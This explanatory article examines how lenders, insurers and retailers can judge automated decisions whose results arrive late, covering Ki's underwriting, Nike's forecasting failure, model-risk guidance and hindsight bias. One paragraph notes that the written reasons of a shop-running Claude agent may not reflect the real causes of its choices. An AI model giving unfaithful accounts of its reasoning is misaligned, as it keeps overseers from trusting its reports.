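A recent underwriting year can also look worse than it will turn out, because an insurer bears many of its costs before it has earned most of its premiums. In lending, by contrast, young loans look healthier than old ones. Helios (2023), which invests in Lloyd's syndicates, told shareholders that it recognised underwriting profits three years late and that its enlarged 2022 portfolio showed a loss at 12 months.

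Ki's first estimate of claims for 2021, $124.1 million, covered only the half of the premiums that Ki had earned by December. If the other half produced claims at the same rate, the estimate for the full year's policies would rise to about $246 million. Only an increase well beyond that would suggest that Ki had underestimated the claims. A fair comparison with a later estimate would therefore express each one as a share of the premiums earned by its date.

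In its 2023 accounts, Ki (2024) raised its estimates of claims from earlier years, mainly because of Winter Storm Elliott, which added 2.7 points to its 2023 claims ratio. The storm struck North America in the last days of December 2022, so Ki had only a few weeks to estimate its cost for that year's accounts. The revision is evidence about early estimates rather than the algorithm's choices, because a person who had taken the same shares of the same policies would have faced the same problem.

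Insurers often revise old estimates downwards as well. According to S&P Global, such reductions took 2.5 points off the combined ratio of the whole Lloyd's market in 2024 and 1.7 points in 2025. Ki's increase did not fall in either year, so these figures don't show that Ki estimated claims less accurately than its rivals.

Meanwhile, Ki has grown. Ki (2026) reports that its platform handled $1.11 billion of premiums in 2025, including $205.5 million for other insurers. Reinsurance News reports that a fifth such insurer, Tokio Marine Kiln, joined in the first half of 2026. These insurers know the business, but when they chose to let Ki's system commit their money, the claims on Ki's recent policies had not yet matured. On the usual Lloyd's timetable, the 2025 policies won't reach 36 months until the end of 2027.

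### Nike's wrong shoes

In 1999 Nike bought software from i2 Technologies to forecast demand and plan supply, for $10 million according to Dolfing (2022). The software used statistical methods, not anything like a modern language model, to predict future sales from past ones. According to CIO's *Nike Rebounds*, during 2000 it ordered far too many Air Garnett basketball shoes from Asian factories, while orders for Air Jordans were lost or deleted.

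Once Nike noticed the faults, its staff began moving the forecasts into the planning program by hand, sometimes every week. Consultants built databases to bypass parts of the software. Nike says it had fixed the faults by November 2000, but factories had already acted on the bad orders.

The public learned of the problem on 26 February 2001, when Nike announced after the stock market closed that the faults would cut its shoe sales for the quarter by $80 million to $100 million. The next day Nike's shares fell 19% and i2's fell 22%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *I2 Shares Plunge After Complaint on Product* (2001). This first public reaction came about three months after the repair, and shareholders later sued. Nike's profit for the quarter was $97 million, at least $48 million below forecast according to Baseline.

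Later accounts are unclear about the size of the loss. CIO puts the lost sales at more than $100 million, and Dolfing writes that the affair cost Nike an estimated $100 million. But each lost sale also saved Nike the cost of making the shoes. If Nike kept about 40% of its revenue after production costs, $100 million in lost sales would have cost it about $40 million, plus whatever it lost by selling the surplus shoes cheaply. An analyst's figure of $400 million, which CFO reported at the time, was the cost of a much wider project that included i2's software.

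Nike blamed the software, and i2 blamed the way Nike had customised it. The repairs support i2's side to some extent, because much of the work was getting the forecasting and planning programs to exchange data. CIO argues instead that Nike didn't need this kind of forecast for its shoes, because retailers committed to their orders far in advance and Nike could have planned from those. In spring 2001 Nike moved its short- and medium-range planning for sneakers to another company's system, but it kept i2's forecasting software for clothing. That choice suggests the software wasn't simply broken, though clothing was a smaller business where mistakes would have cost less.

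Rerunning the software on the original sales data, with and without Nike's changes, might have settled the dispute. Without such a test, outsiders had to rely on explanations from two companies that each had money at stake.

Nike's wider overhaul later looked more successful. In September 2003, according to Baseline, Nike reported that its gross margin had risen from 41.4% to 43.0% in a year, and its finance chief attributed three-quarters of the improvement to a tighter supply chain and cleaner inventories. This was Nike's own assessment, and the improvement can't be credited to the sneaker forecasts, which Nike had dropped two years earlier.

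In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let an agent built on Anthropic's Claude model run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent found suppliers, ordered stock and set prices, and it lost money. One of its worst decisions was to buy metal cubes and sell them for less than they had cost. Because the agent worked through written messages, Anthropic could read what it had been asked and how it had answered before each purchase. Nike had no comparable record of why its software ordered the wrong shoes. However, the reasons a language model writes down may not be the real causes of its decision, and an office shop is a very small test.

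### Choosing what to publish

Companies can change a result by changing how they calculate it. For 2024, Ki (2026) gives a combined ratio of 98.2%, 95.2% without the one-off costs of becoming independent, and 83.2% after *discounting*. Discounting values a claim that Ki will pay in 2030 at less than its full amount, because Ki can earn interest on the money until then. All three figures are legitimate, but they can move in opposite directions, so a reader who sees only one could draw the wrong conclusion. In the first half of 2026, the undiscounted ratio improved from 95.9% to 88.2%, while the discounted one worsened from 73.8% to 75.6%, according to Reinsurance News.

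Companies also change their definitions between reports. Upstart revised how it calculates its conversion rate, the share of loan enquiries that end in a loan, in the last quarter of 2025, shortly after telling investors about Model 22's overreaction. It recalculated the earlier figures to match, so readers can still compare periods, but they need the originally published figures to see how large the fall in lending looked at the time. Upstart also stopped giving quarterly financial forecasts in 2026 and now gives only annual ones, which leaves outsiders fewer early predictions to check.

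Press coverage also makes failures look more common than they are. Suppose 1,000 companies install new ordering software, and it fails badly at 50 of them. If journalists write about 40 of the failures and 60 of the other companies, 40% of the published cases are failures, although the true rate is 5%. Companies' own announcements tend to make the software look more successful than it is, because a firm has little reason to publicise software that made no difference. Nike's case can help trace how a bad order turns into a lost sale, but it can't show how often ordering software fails.

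Upstart's note pools provide the best evidence of the three because an outside agency published a forecast before the results came in, and later published how far losses had exceeded it. Nike's lost sales are much harder to check because they depend on Nike's own estimate of what it would have sold. Ki's evidence falls between the two. Auditors examined its first estimate of claims, and Ki can correct that estimate in later accounts, but readers won't be able to tell how much the algorithm helped or hurt unless Ki also publishes the results of the policies it declined.

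## What supervisors require lenders and insurers to check

Companies choose most of what they publish about their automated decisions, but a bank supervisor can ask to see a model's predictions next to the defaults that followed. In the United States, the main guidance on how banks should make that comparison was SR 11-7, issued in April 2011. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with SR 26-2. Both documents tell banks to do *outcomes analysis*, which means comparing a model's outputs with what later happened, but only SR 11-7 deals with the wait for results.

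### Early checks on long-horizon models

In the OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), regulators told banks to back-test models with long forecast horizons by comparing forecasts with actual results from a period the developers hadn't used to build the model. Because those results take a long time to arrive, banks were also to test over shorter periods, with "early warning" measures starting very shortly after a model came into use. Regulators said these measures did not replace the full-length test.

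The lender in the earlier examples that makes 10,000 loans a month would have lost less than half as much if it had counted defaults at three months. But in the car-loan trial run by Jansen and colleagues, a bank that relied only on early measures would have missed the machine's advantage on defaults.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) covers outcomes analysis in two paragraphs. Banks are to compare outputs with real outcomes, and large or persistent errors may call for adjusting or rebuilding the model. The analysis "can take many forms", including back-testing, and the bank's approach depends on the model's objectives, its methodology and the available data. The two paragraphs give no instructions for long horizons and don't mention early-warning measures. They also omit the 2011 advice to match the timing of back-tests to the model's forecast horizon.

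A bank can still run early checks, and the new text's separate passage on monitoring would easily cover them. Banks have had 15 years to build their procedures around the old text, and few seem likely to drop them. The omission probably matters more to a bank setting up its first machine-learning model now, because anyone there who proposes paying for early checks can no longer cite a sentence in which supervisors ask for them.

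Two warnings from 2011 have also disappeared. One was that a bank whose credit models are slow to reflect changes in underwriting could make costly decisions before it became apparent that the models had deteriorated. The other was that model users rarely challenge results that favour them, and may think the risk is low because outcomes look good so far, as they usually do on new loans.

Neither text covers refused applicants, so a bank could comply fully with either one and never discover that its model was rejecting people who would have repaid.

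### Who does the checking

Both texts rely on *effective challenge*, meaning critical analysis by people who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective and have the standing to get it changed. Standing matters a great deal when results are late, because someone who wants to withdraw a profitable model based on three months of defaults will have to argue from weak evidence against colleagues who are meeting their sales targets.

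The regulators changed several other instructions that affect how well a bank can look back.

| Subject | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic review | At least once a year | Frequency depends on the model |
| Staff overriding a model | Examine the reasons and track how overrides turn out | No instruction |
| List of models | Includes recently retired models and the names of those responsible | Covers models in use or under development, with enough information to understand their risks |
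| Top-level responsibility | The board, which delegates to senior management | No mention of either |
| Bought-in models | Analyse outcomes using the bank's own results | Analyse outcomes, with no mention of whose results |

The change to the list of models matters because a mortgage lender that replaces its model every two years will see most of the defaults each model was used to predict only after replacing it. If the lender has also removed the old model from its records, nobody can compare those defaults with the model's predictions.

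Under the 2011 text, each model had an "owner" who was ultimately accountable for its use and performance. Under the new text, sound practice is to identify the individuals responsible for each main activity, from development to monitoring, and to address conflicts of interest between them. That could work as well as the old arrangement, but it makes it easier for a bank to name a developer and a validator without making anyone accountable for the loans.

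*Validation*, the critical check of whether a model works as intended, generally comes before first use. Both texts allow exceptions. Under the 2011 text, staff could grant temporary exceptions, subject to controls such as a timeline for finishing the validation. The 2026 text gives an urgent business need as an example of a reason to use a model before validation. It suggests limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely, but does not mention a timeline.

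A lender can't complete outcomes analysis on a new kind of loan before first use, because there are no outcomes yet, so a limit on lending is a sensible control. If the large lender had limited its new model to 1,000 loans a month, the unnoticed rise in defaults from 5% to 6% would have cost it about $0.9 million, instead of $7.2 million, by the time it had enough 12-month results to be confident of the rise, though reaching that point would have taken about three months longer.

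Banks that buy a model often can't see its code or data, but regulators still advise them to validate it and monitor its accuracy. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which reproduces the 2026 text, adds that a bank can use the results to support adjustments to the model's output. Neither version of the guidance resolves the difficulty for a small bank, whose own loans may be too few to reveal a problem for years and whose vendor's pooled results come from other banks' customers.

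Regulators are also revising their wider guidance on suppliers. The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* reports that the proposal, open for comment until 16 November 2026, would let banks accept some remaining risk where reducing it is impractical.

### Banks and systems outside the guidance

The regulators expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also be relevant to a smaller bank with unusually many or complex models, or with activities outside traditional community banking. A community bank that funds loans chosen by an online platform's model could well fit that description, but the text is ambiguous. SR 26-2 does not cover nonbank lenders, though Fannie Mae's 2026 framework applies to many mortgage companies through their contracts.

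The guidance contains no enforceable standards, and the regulators state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". Regulations cited in a footnote have set the same general policy for supervisory guidance since 2021. According to the footnote, supervisors may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. An examiner who finds that a bank has never compared its predictions with its defaults would therefore have to show that the neglect was unsafe, and with recent loans the damage may not be visible yet.

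The definition of a model covers complex quantitative methods based on statistical, economic or financial theory. This includes a machine-learning model fitted to past loans and probably an ordinary scoring model. It doesn't include a fixed rule with no such theory behind it, such as refusing everyone who has been in their job for less than a year. Footnote 3 also excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are to decide for themselves what controls those systems need.

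The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, also withdrew the agency's 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models. It said the three regulators planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". That request had apparently not appeared by the end of November. The FDIC published its own request for information that autumn, but it concerns examinations of banks' information technology, not model risk (FedScoop, *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*).

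### Examining agents that make credit decisions

On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued a framework for its own examiners that partly fills the gap left by footnote 3. It covers "Super Intelligence", the federal government's new term for AI, and lists credit decisions first among the uses that examiners should evaluate (OCC, 2026). The framework is aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems and is not binding. The law firm Mayer Brown notes, in *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), that it is written largely in terms of what a bank "may" or "could" do.

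The main idea is that controls should grow with the harm a system could cause, however simple the system is. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) describes four illustrative risk tiers, with real-time credit decisions in the top tier and AI-assisted underwriting in the second. This roughly matches the difference between a system that decides and one that advises, though a system whose advice staff always follow may also belong in the top tier.

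Examiners may consider how reversible a decision is, how much autonomy the system has and whether anyone can trace its reasoning, according to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*. The factors listed there do not include how long it takes to discover a mistake. A payment agent and an underwriting agent could therefore be in the same tier, even though the bank would discover a wrong payment within days and a bad mortgage only after years.

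Two of the framework's suggestions would still help when results arrive late. A bank may write testable limits on what an agent is allowed to do, and anything outside those limits may count as a control failure "even when the resulting output or action appears reasonable". If an agent with a $20,000 loan limit approves a loan for $30,000, the bank can record the failure the same day, whether or not the borrower eventually repays. On validation, Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports the OCC's view that a single check may be insufficient when a system's outputs vary or when updates and new prompts change its behaviour. A lender whose agent changes every few months would need to record which version approved each loan, or its default figures will combine results from different versions.

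### Named managers in Britain

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, set out its expectations on model risk in supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. The statement applies to UK banks and building societies that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The PRA expects these firms to set thresholds for acceptable performance, monitor models against them and revalidate models periodically. Moody's *One inventory, one lifecycle* notes that the statement also covers decision-support tools and AI components embedded in a bank's workflow.

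The PRA expects each of these banks to make a named senior manager responsible for its whole approach to model risk. Under a separate set of laws and rules, the *senior managers regime*, the regulator can fine or ban a manager if the bank breaks a regulatory requirement in the area that manager is responsible for. The regulator must show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. In 2023 the PRA fined the former chief information officer of TSB, a British bank, £81,620 over his supervision of a supplier before a computer migration that went wrong in 2018.

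A manager might face a penalty like this for ignoring three months of warnings about a high default rate, if the bank broke a rule as a result, but not for the high default rate alone. Unlike the American guidance, the regime therefore gives one person a reason to ask for early measures and to keep a record of having read them. SS1/23 itself is a statement of expectations, and a bank that falls short of them is not automatically fined.

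### Duties in European law

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they assess people's creditworthiness, or if they assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The high-risk category does not cover car insurance, home insurance or lending to companies. The duties for high-risk systems of these kinds now start on 2 December 2027. People have disputed whether a simple scoring model fitted by regression counts as AI under the Act.

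Under the Act, the *provider*, which develops the system or has it developed, must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. The *deployer*, such as a bank that buys the system, must monitor how it operates and suspend it if it presents a serious enough risk. A bank that builds its own system has both sets of duties. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms.

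Under the AI Act, deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, which is half of a 12-month maturity window. Banks and insurers keep theirs with the records that financial law already requires, so they may hold them for longer. Financial firms can also meet the deployer's general monitoring duty by following existing rules on internal governance.

One of those laws contains a clearer instruction than the Act. At least once a year, European banks that use their own models to set capital must compare the default rate they predicted for each grade of borrower with the actual rate, and explain any result outside the expected range. Each prediction covers one year, but the comparison includes loans of every age, so a mortgage default in year four counts. The comparison tests the borrower's current grade, so a bank could pass every year by downgrading struggling borrowers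 promptly, even if the model that approved them remained too lenient.

The EU's new consumer credit directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, lets an applicant who is assessed by automated means ask for human intervention, including an explanation and a review of the decision. The directive covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, and mortgages have separate rules. National law sets the penalties. If the lender later finds that it carried out the assessment badly, it generally can't cancel the loan or worsen its terms for that reason.

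This right to a review is unusual because it makes lenders look again at refusals. Each refusal they reverse becomes a loan that is either repaid or not, so over time a lender could learn something about the people its model rejects. These loans can't replace random approvals, because they wouldn't be a fair sample. Applicants who ask for a review and win it will differ from those who give up.

### What insurers must compare

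Insurance law has long required companies to review their past claims estimates. Each year, US property and liability insurers file a table showing how their estimates for the past ten years of accidents have changed. Ten years is long enough for a bad estimate to become apparent in most kinds of cover. In the EU, every insurer's actuaries must compare their best estimates with actual claims and give an opinion on the company's overall underwriting policy. These duties are firmer than anything in SR 26-2.

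However, the comparison covers total claims for a line of business, so, like Ki's accounts, it can't isolate the effect of an algorithm's choice of policies.

In December 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the joint body of US state insurance regulators, adopted a model bulletin on AI, which about half the states have since issued in some form. Under the bulletin, each insurer should have a written programme for governing its AI systems, including those bought from vendors. The programme should cover validation, retesting and checks for drift. Its main aim is to protect customers from inaccurate or unfairly discriminatory decisions. The bulletin creates no new penalties, but regulators can enforce existing insurance law against an insurer whose system breaks it.

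Since 2025 the commissioners have also been developing an evaluation tool, a common set of questions for examiners to put to insurers. The questions cover how widely a company uses AI, how it governs that use, which systems carry high risk and what data those systems use. The answers could show a commissioner whether a company has a plan for comparing prices with claims, but not yet whether its prices for long-tail cover were right, because those claims can arrive years after the policy is sold.

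| Rules | Who looks back | At what | When | Possible penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2, US banks | People the bank chooses | A model's outputs and later results | The bank decides | None for non-compliance alone |
| SS1/23, UK banks | Validators, with a senior manager responsible | Performance against set thresholds | Regularly, depending on the model | Fines or bans for managers in some cases |
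| EU AI Act | Provider and deployer | Performance and risks in use | Throughout the system's life, from December 2027 | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU consumer credit directive | A person at the lender | One automated assessment | When the applicant asks | Set by national law |
| NAIC bulletin, US insurers | The insurer and state examiners | Governance, testing and drift | During use and at examinations | Set by state insurance law |

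### How much checking takes place

Published surveys cover banks' committees and policies more than whether banks compare predictions with defaults. In Moody's research with the trade publication Risk.net, 58% of retail banks and 52% of commercial banks described their management of model risk as mature. "Mature" meant having a central list of models, ranking them by risk, validating them independently and overseeing them. A bank could do all of this without ever checking its 12-month forecasts against 12-month results. The banks also rated themselves, and Moody's sells products and advice in this field.

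The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed UK financial firms in 2024, before the latest agents were available. 84% of the firms said they had people accountable for their use of AI, and 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used. An accountable person is useful, but can do little with an early warning from a system the firm does not understand.

Supervisors have been collecting more detailed answers in private. By June 2026 the OCC and the Federal Reserve were using routine examinations to ask banks to map their use of AI in areas such as lending, according to unnamed sources in CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. By October regulators also wanted to know whether banks could track and audit AI agents' decisions, according to sources in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears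 mount, sources say* (2026). Much of this second round concerned agents used in cybersecurity. For lending, the most useful question would be simpler: for each model, what is the oldest group of loans whose results the bank has compared with the original predictions? If supervisors published the answers in aggregate, outsiders could see how much checking the guidance produces.

### Orders for stock and supplies

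No supervisor requires a shop or manufacturer to compare its ordering system's forecasts with its sales, and the AI Act does not list ordinary stock ordering as high-risk. Accounting rules require a partial check, because a company must write down stock that it can no longer sell for what it cost. This reveals the loss on unsold coats, but not the sales a shop lost by ordering too few. Directors must also take reasonable care in running the company, and a listed company that misleads investors about a failure can face a lawsuit, as Nike did after its ordering software went wrong.

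A law adopted by nearly every US state allows software to form a binding contract without human review, so a company usually can't escape a bad order by blaming its agent. It can try to recover the loss from the agent's vendor only if their contract allows it. Mayer Brown advises banks to specify which actions an agent may take and the exact threshold at which it must stop and ask a person, and the same terms would suit a retailer. A retailer would also want the vendor to keep the agent's logs until the goods have sold, and to allow claims for at least that long.

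Such terms are easier to enforce when an agent places a forbidden order than when it places a permitted but unwise one. Suppose a retailer's contract lets an agent spend up to $50,000 on an order. An $80,000 order for coats breaks the limit as soon as the agent places it, even if every coat later sells at full price. If the agent instead spends $40,000 on coats that nobody wants, it has stayed within the limit, and the retailer will probably bear the loss unless the vendor promised a certain standard of forecasting.

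## Who should judge past decisions

A lender correctly estimates that an applicant has a 5% chance of defaulting within 12 months. With the figures used earlier, a default costs $6,000 and a repaid loan earns $526, so the loan is worth about $200 on average. The lender approves it, and the borrower defaults in month nine. A manager reviewing the file sees that the borrower had changed jobs twice in three years and asks how anyone could have missed that warning sign.

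The approval was sound, and the lender should make the same loan again. The manager may be making two well-known errors. *Hindsight bias* is the tendency to believe, after learning a result, that it was more predictable than it was. *Outcome bias* is the tendency to rate a decision lower because it turned out badly, even when the judge knows exactly what the risks were.

### How knowing the result changes the verdict

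The best-known demonstration of hindsight bias is a 1975 study, which a medical journal reprinted as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. Fischhoff gave students in Israel short accounts of past events, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and listed four possible outcomes for each. Some students estimated the chance of each outcome without knowing the result. Others made the same estimates after reading that a particular outcome had occurred, which was often untrue.

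Students who didn't know the result gave the British a 34% chance of victory on average, while those who had read that the British won gave them 57%. The average estimate for a Gurkha victory was likewise 21% among students who didn't know the result and 38% among those who had read that the Gurkhas won. In all 24 comparisons, students who had read about an outcome rated it more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

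The students also disagreed about which facts mattered. Those who believed the British had won gave more weight to a sentence about British officers learning caution after early defeats. Similarly, after a borrower defaults, two job changes can look decisive even if the underwriter had good reason to give them little weight.

Asking people to ignore the result barely helped. In a second experiment, 80 students tried to answer as they would have done without knowing what happened, and the average difference was still 9.2 points. In a third, 94 students guessed what uninformed students had said, and the difference was 8.7 points.

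Hindsight bias had featured in more than 800 papers by 2012, according to the review *Hindsight bias* (2012), but later researchers have not always found the effect. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists one successful and two failed replications of Fischhoff's study. The successful one had 890 participants and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025), one of the failures, repeated the second experiment with 431 people in Brazil, found no significant difference, and put the combined effect at 0.12. The other failed replication also examined depressive symptoms and describes its result in almost the same words, so the two may share data. The bias is probably real, but its size seems to vary a lot.

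The evidence for outcome bias is more consistent. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions, including the risks, and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking from −3 to +3. A doctor's decision to go ahead with heart surgery that kills 8% of patients scored 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Another experiment used bets on a fair roulette wheel, so nobody could suspect that the gambler had overlooked something. Choosing an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200 scored 7.5 when the bet won and −6.5 when it lost, on a scale from −30 to +30.

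Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the surgery case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. They rated the decision 1.78 on average when the surgery succeeded and 0.68 when it failed. In the original study, Baron and Hershey asked eight people whether outcomes should count, and seven said they shouldn't. Only 44 people in the 2023 study took that view, and even they rated the decision higher when the surgery succeeded. A lender therefore can't assume that its reviewers will agree that outcomes shouldn't count, or that those who agree will ignore outcomes in their ratings.

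Aiyer and colleagues also found that people rated a failed operation lower when the doctor had chosen it (0.45) than when the patient had (0.90), but rated successful operations about the same whoever had chosen them. People who decide on behalf of others, such as a lender's staff, might face similarly harsh judgments when their decisions turn out badly, though the study did not include loans.

### What a default can show

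Results are still useful evidence. Baron and Hershey point out that a judge who doesn't know everything the decision-maker knew can fairly take the outcome into account. Outcomes from a series of similar decisions can also improve the estimate of a risk.

Suppose a lender makes 10,000 loans. It handles 9,000 properly, and these have a 5% risk of default. It misreads a document in the other 1,000, which have a 20% risk.

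| | Defaulted | Repaid |
|---|---|---|
| Sound approvals | 450 | 8,550 |
| Faulty approvals | 200 | 800 |

A default raises the chance that a loan's file contains a mistake from 10% to 31%. That is a good reason to review the file, but more than two-thirds of the defaults followed sound approvals. A lender that reviews only defaulted loans will also miss 800 of its 1,000 faulty approvals.

The lender should therefore also review a random sample. If it checked 400 loans chosen at random and reviewers caught every mistake, they would find about 40 faulty ones and could estimate the true rate of faulty loans at roughly 7% to 13%. The lender should sample refused applications too, because a reviewer can spot a misread income without a repayment record.

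If the lender had predicted a 5% chance of default for every loan, a total of 650 defaults would show that its forecasts were too low as a group. But an unexpected recession could produce the same gap between predicted and actual defaults as a thousand misread documents, so the total alone doesn't show that anyone was at fault.

Reviewers can avoid much of hindsight bias by judging each file before they learn the result. Someone else mixes files of repaid and defaulted loans and removes everything dated after the decision. The reviewer writes a verdict, then sees what happened and considers whether it reveals something the lender should have known. This is probably safer than warning reviewers about the bias. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that warnings have no discernible effect, although helping people reconstruct past perspectives might work. Researchers who study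 how people judge auditors' negligence have been more hopeful about simple instructions.

Blind review works best for consumer loans, because reviewers are unlikely to remember one borrower among thousands. In corporate lending, the reviewer will probably recognise a company that went bankrupt.

### Choosing the judge

A good judge understands the decision, has nothing to gain from the verdict, can get the system changed, and is still there when the results arrive. No candidate meets all four conditions. The entries below describe typical arrangements, and individual firms differ.

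| Possible judge | Knowledge | Independence | Power to change the system | Still there when results arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive who delegated the decision | Knows the aims and limits, but few individual cases | Low | High | Uncertain after several years |
| Developer or vendor | Knows the model best, but may not see the results | Low | High over the model, none over lending policy | The firm may be, the original team less often |
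| Credit-review or validation team | Good, if it has the files | Fairly high | Can object, and sometimes block | The team usually is, its members may not be |
| Internal audit | Better on procedures than on models | High for an internal team | Indirect, through the board | The team usually is |
| Outside auditor | Sees estimates in the accounts and few individual decisions | Fairly high, though the company pays the fee | Little beyond the accounts | Partners rotate |
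| Another AI system | Can read every file, but only what the lender recorded | Depends on who built it and on what | None, unless people act on its findings | The vendor may have withdrawn it |

The executive has the strongest claim to answer for the decision. In *The three-year test*, Shabad (2026) argues that people can be accountable only for decisions they made themselves, when they understood the context and could have chosen differently. Shabad, a former corporate security chief, proposes asking whether a senior leader could defend a major decision from three years ago under hostile questioning, without preparation or documents.

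Shabad's test is a reasonable way to find out whether leaders understood what they delegated, but a poor way to reach a verdict, because memory shifts towards what happened. In a study that Fischhoff describes, people predicted what President Nixon would do on his 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Afterwards, if they believed an event had occurred, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had. An executive could therefore pass the test by sincerely describing reasoning that nobody used at the time.

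Shabad's main example also supports keeping better records. Danske Bank's directors could not answer some of the Danish regulator's questions about its money-laundering scandal, and the regulator found that the bank had documented its decisions inadequately.

Long delays make the executive less likely to be available. If 15% of people leave or change jobs each year, about 93% of buyers will still be in the same job after 22 weeks, when a coat order can be judged, but only 52% of lending executives will be after four years, when many mortgage defaults occur. Shabad adds that experienced staff who leave take the reasons for past exceptions with them, and that newcomers who have only reviewed a system's recommendations may never learn to do the analysis themselves. Both problems could also weaken the teams that are supposed to check the executive.

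A developer may be the only person who can tell whether a model failed because of bad data or because borrowers changed. A vendor may also be able to compare results across several lenders. But it wants to sell the next version, so it has a reason to blame the economy or the customer, as Nike's software supplier did.

For most lenders, the best choice to judge past decisions is the credit-review or validation team, whose job already includes challenging models. The main difficulty is that the same team may have approved the model. If a validator approved it in 2022, someone else should judge its mortgage decisions in 2026.

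Internal auditors are better placed to run the process. Under the 2011 US guidance, their role was to assess whether a bank was managing model risk effectively, without repeating the validators' work. They could choose the random sample, hide the results and check that reviews took place on the promised dates, but few of them could judge whether 5% was a reasonable forecast for a particular borrower.

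International auditing standards require outside auditors to review how a company's earlier accounting estimates turned out, but not in order to question judgements that were appropriate given the information available at the time. This rule is sensible, but auditors apply it only to the accounts. A lender with a bad model can still receive a clean audit opinion if it sets aside enough money for the resulting losses. In the United States, the lead audit partner for a listed company must also rotate off the audit after five years.

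An AI system could read all 120,000 of the large lender's files in a year, while people might manage a few hundred. The lender could test the system for outcome bias much as Baron and Hershey tested their students, by submitting the same file twice and changing only whether the borrower repaid. However, if the reviewing system and the underwriting agent use the same language model, they may make the same mistakes. A recent model's training data may also include the fact that a particular company failed, even if the lender has removed it from the file. A lender should use an AI reviewer's verdicts only to decide which files people read until it has compared those verdicts with careful human reviews of the same files.

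The executive should have to respond in writing to the verdict, whoever delivers it, because the review team usually can't change lending policy itself. A small lender may have only two or three people who understand its model, all of whom worked on it, so it would do better to pay an outside credit specialist to review a sample of past decisions once a year.

### Pay that waits for the results

Finance already has a way to make people care about late results. A bank can award a bonus now but pay part of it over several years, which is called *deferral*. If a problem emerges, the bank can cancel the unpaid part (*malus*) or demand back money it has already paid (*clawback*).

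In the UK, the PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority relaxed their rules on deferring bankers' bonuses in October 2025. PRA's *PS21/25* (2025) sets a minimum deferral period of four years for *material risk takers*, the staff who can significantly affect a bank's risks. Higher-paid senior managers had previously waited up to seven years for their deferred pay, according to the PRA. A bank must now defer 40% of the first £660,000 of a bonus and 60% of anything above that. The changes apply to performance years that began after 16 October 2025, though banks could adopt the shorter deferral sooner, as A&O Shearman's *UK bankers remuneration reform* explains.

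The bank must defer £468,000 of a £1 million bonus. If it pays this in four equal yearly instalments, only £117,000 remains unpaid during the fourth year. If it discovers bad lending three and a half years after the award, it can cancel less than 12% of the bonus. To recover more, it has to use clawback, which UK rules generally allow for at least seven years after the award, but only for misconduct, serious error or a serious failure of risk management.

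The PRA chose four years partly because its own analysis showed that firms had discovered 70% of the bad outcomes of recent risk-taking within that time, and less than half within three years. The other 30% emerged later, and that share could be larger if the analysis counted only problems already discovered, because it would have missed the slowest ones. The analysis also covered every kind of risk-taking, so it is a weak guide to mortgages or liability insurance.

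These UK pay rules exempt staff at small banks, which are the vast majority of banks operating in the UK, and risk takers at larger banks whose pay is below certain limits (Stephenson Harwood, *Further relaxation of UK bankers remuneration rules*, 2024). The analyst who sets a model's cut-off may well earn less than those limits, and a vendor's staff don't work for the bank. The bank could instead hold back part of the vendor's fee until the loans are 24 months old.

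EU law requires banks to defer at least 40% of a risk taker's bonus, or at least 60% of a very large one, generally for at least four years, or five for senior management at significant banks. In the United States, listed companies that correct their published accounts must recover excess incentive pay from executives, whether or not the executives were at fault. The rule covers the three financial years before the company has to make the correction. Bad loans don't normally lead to such a correction, so the rule misses most lending mistakes. In 2010, Congress ordered separate rules on incentive pay at financial firms. Regulators proposed versions in 2011, 2016 and 2024 but had completed none by the end of 2025.

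The evidence that deferring pay makes people more careful is mixed. Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2015) paid bank loan officers in India to assess real past applications. Strong rewards for good loans and penalties for bad ones made the officers examine applications more carefully and lend more profitably, but delaying the payment weakened the effect. In a theoretical model by Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2022), moderate deferral can improve risk management, but very long deferral backfires. The benefit of moderate deferral depends partly on how quickly information about the risks arrives. None of these researchers studied staff who oversee an automated system.

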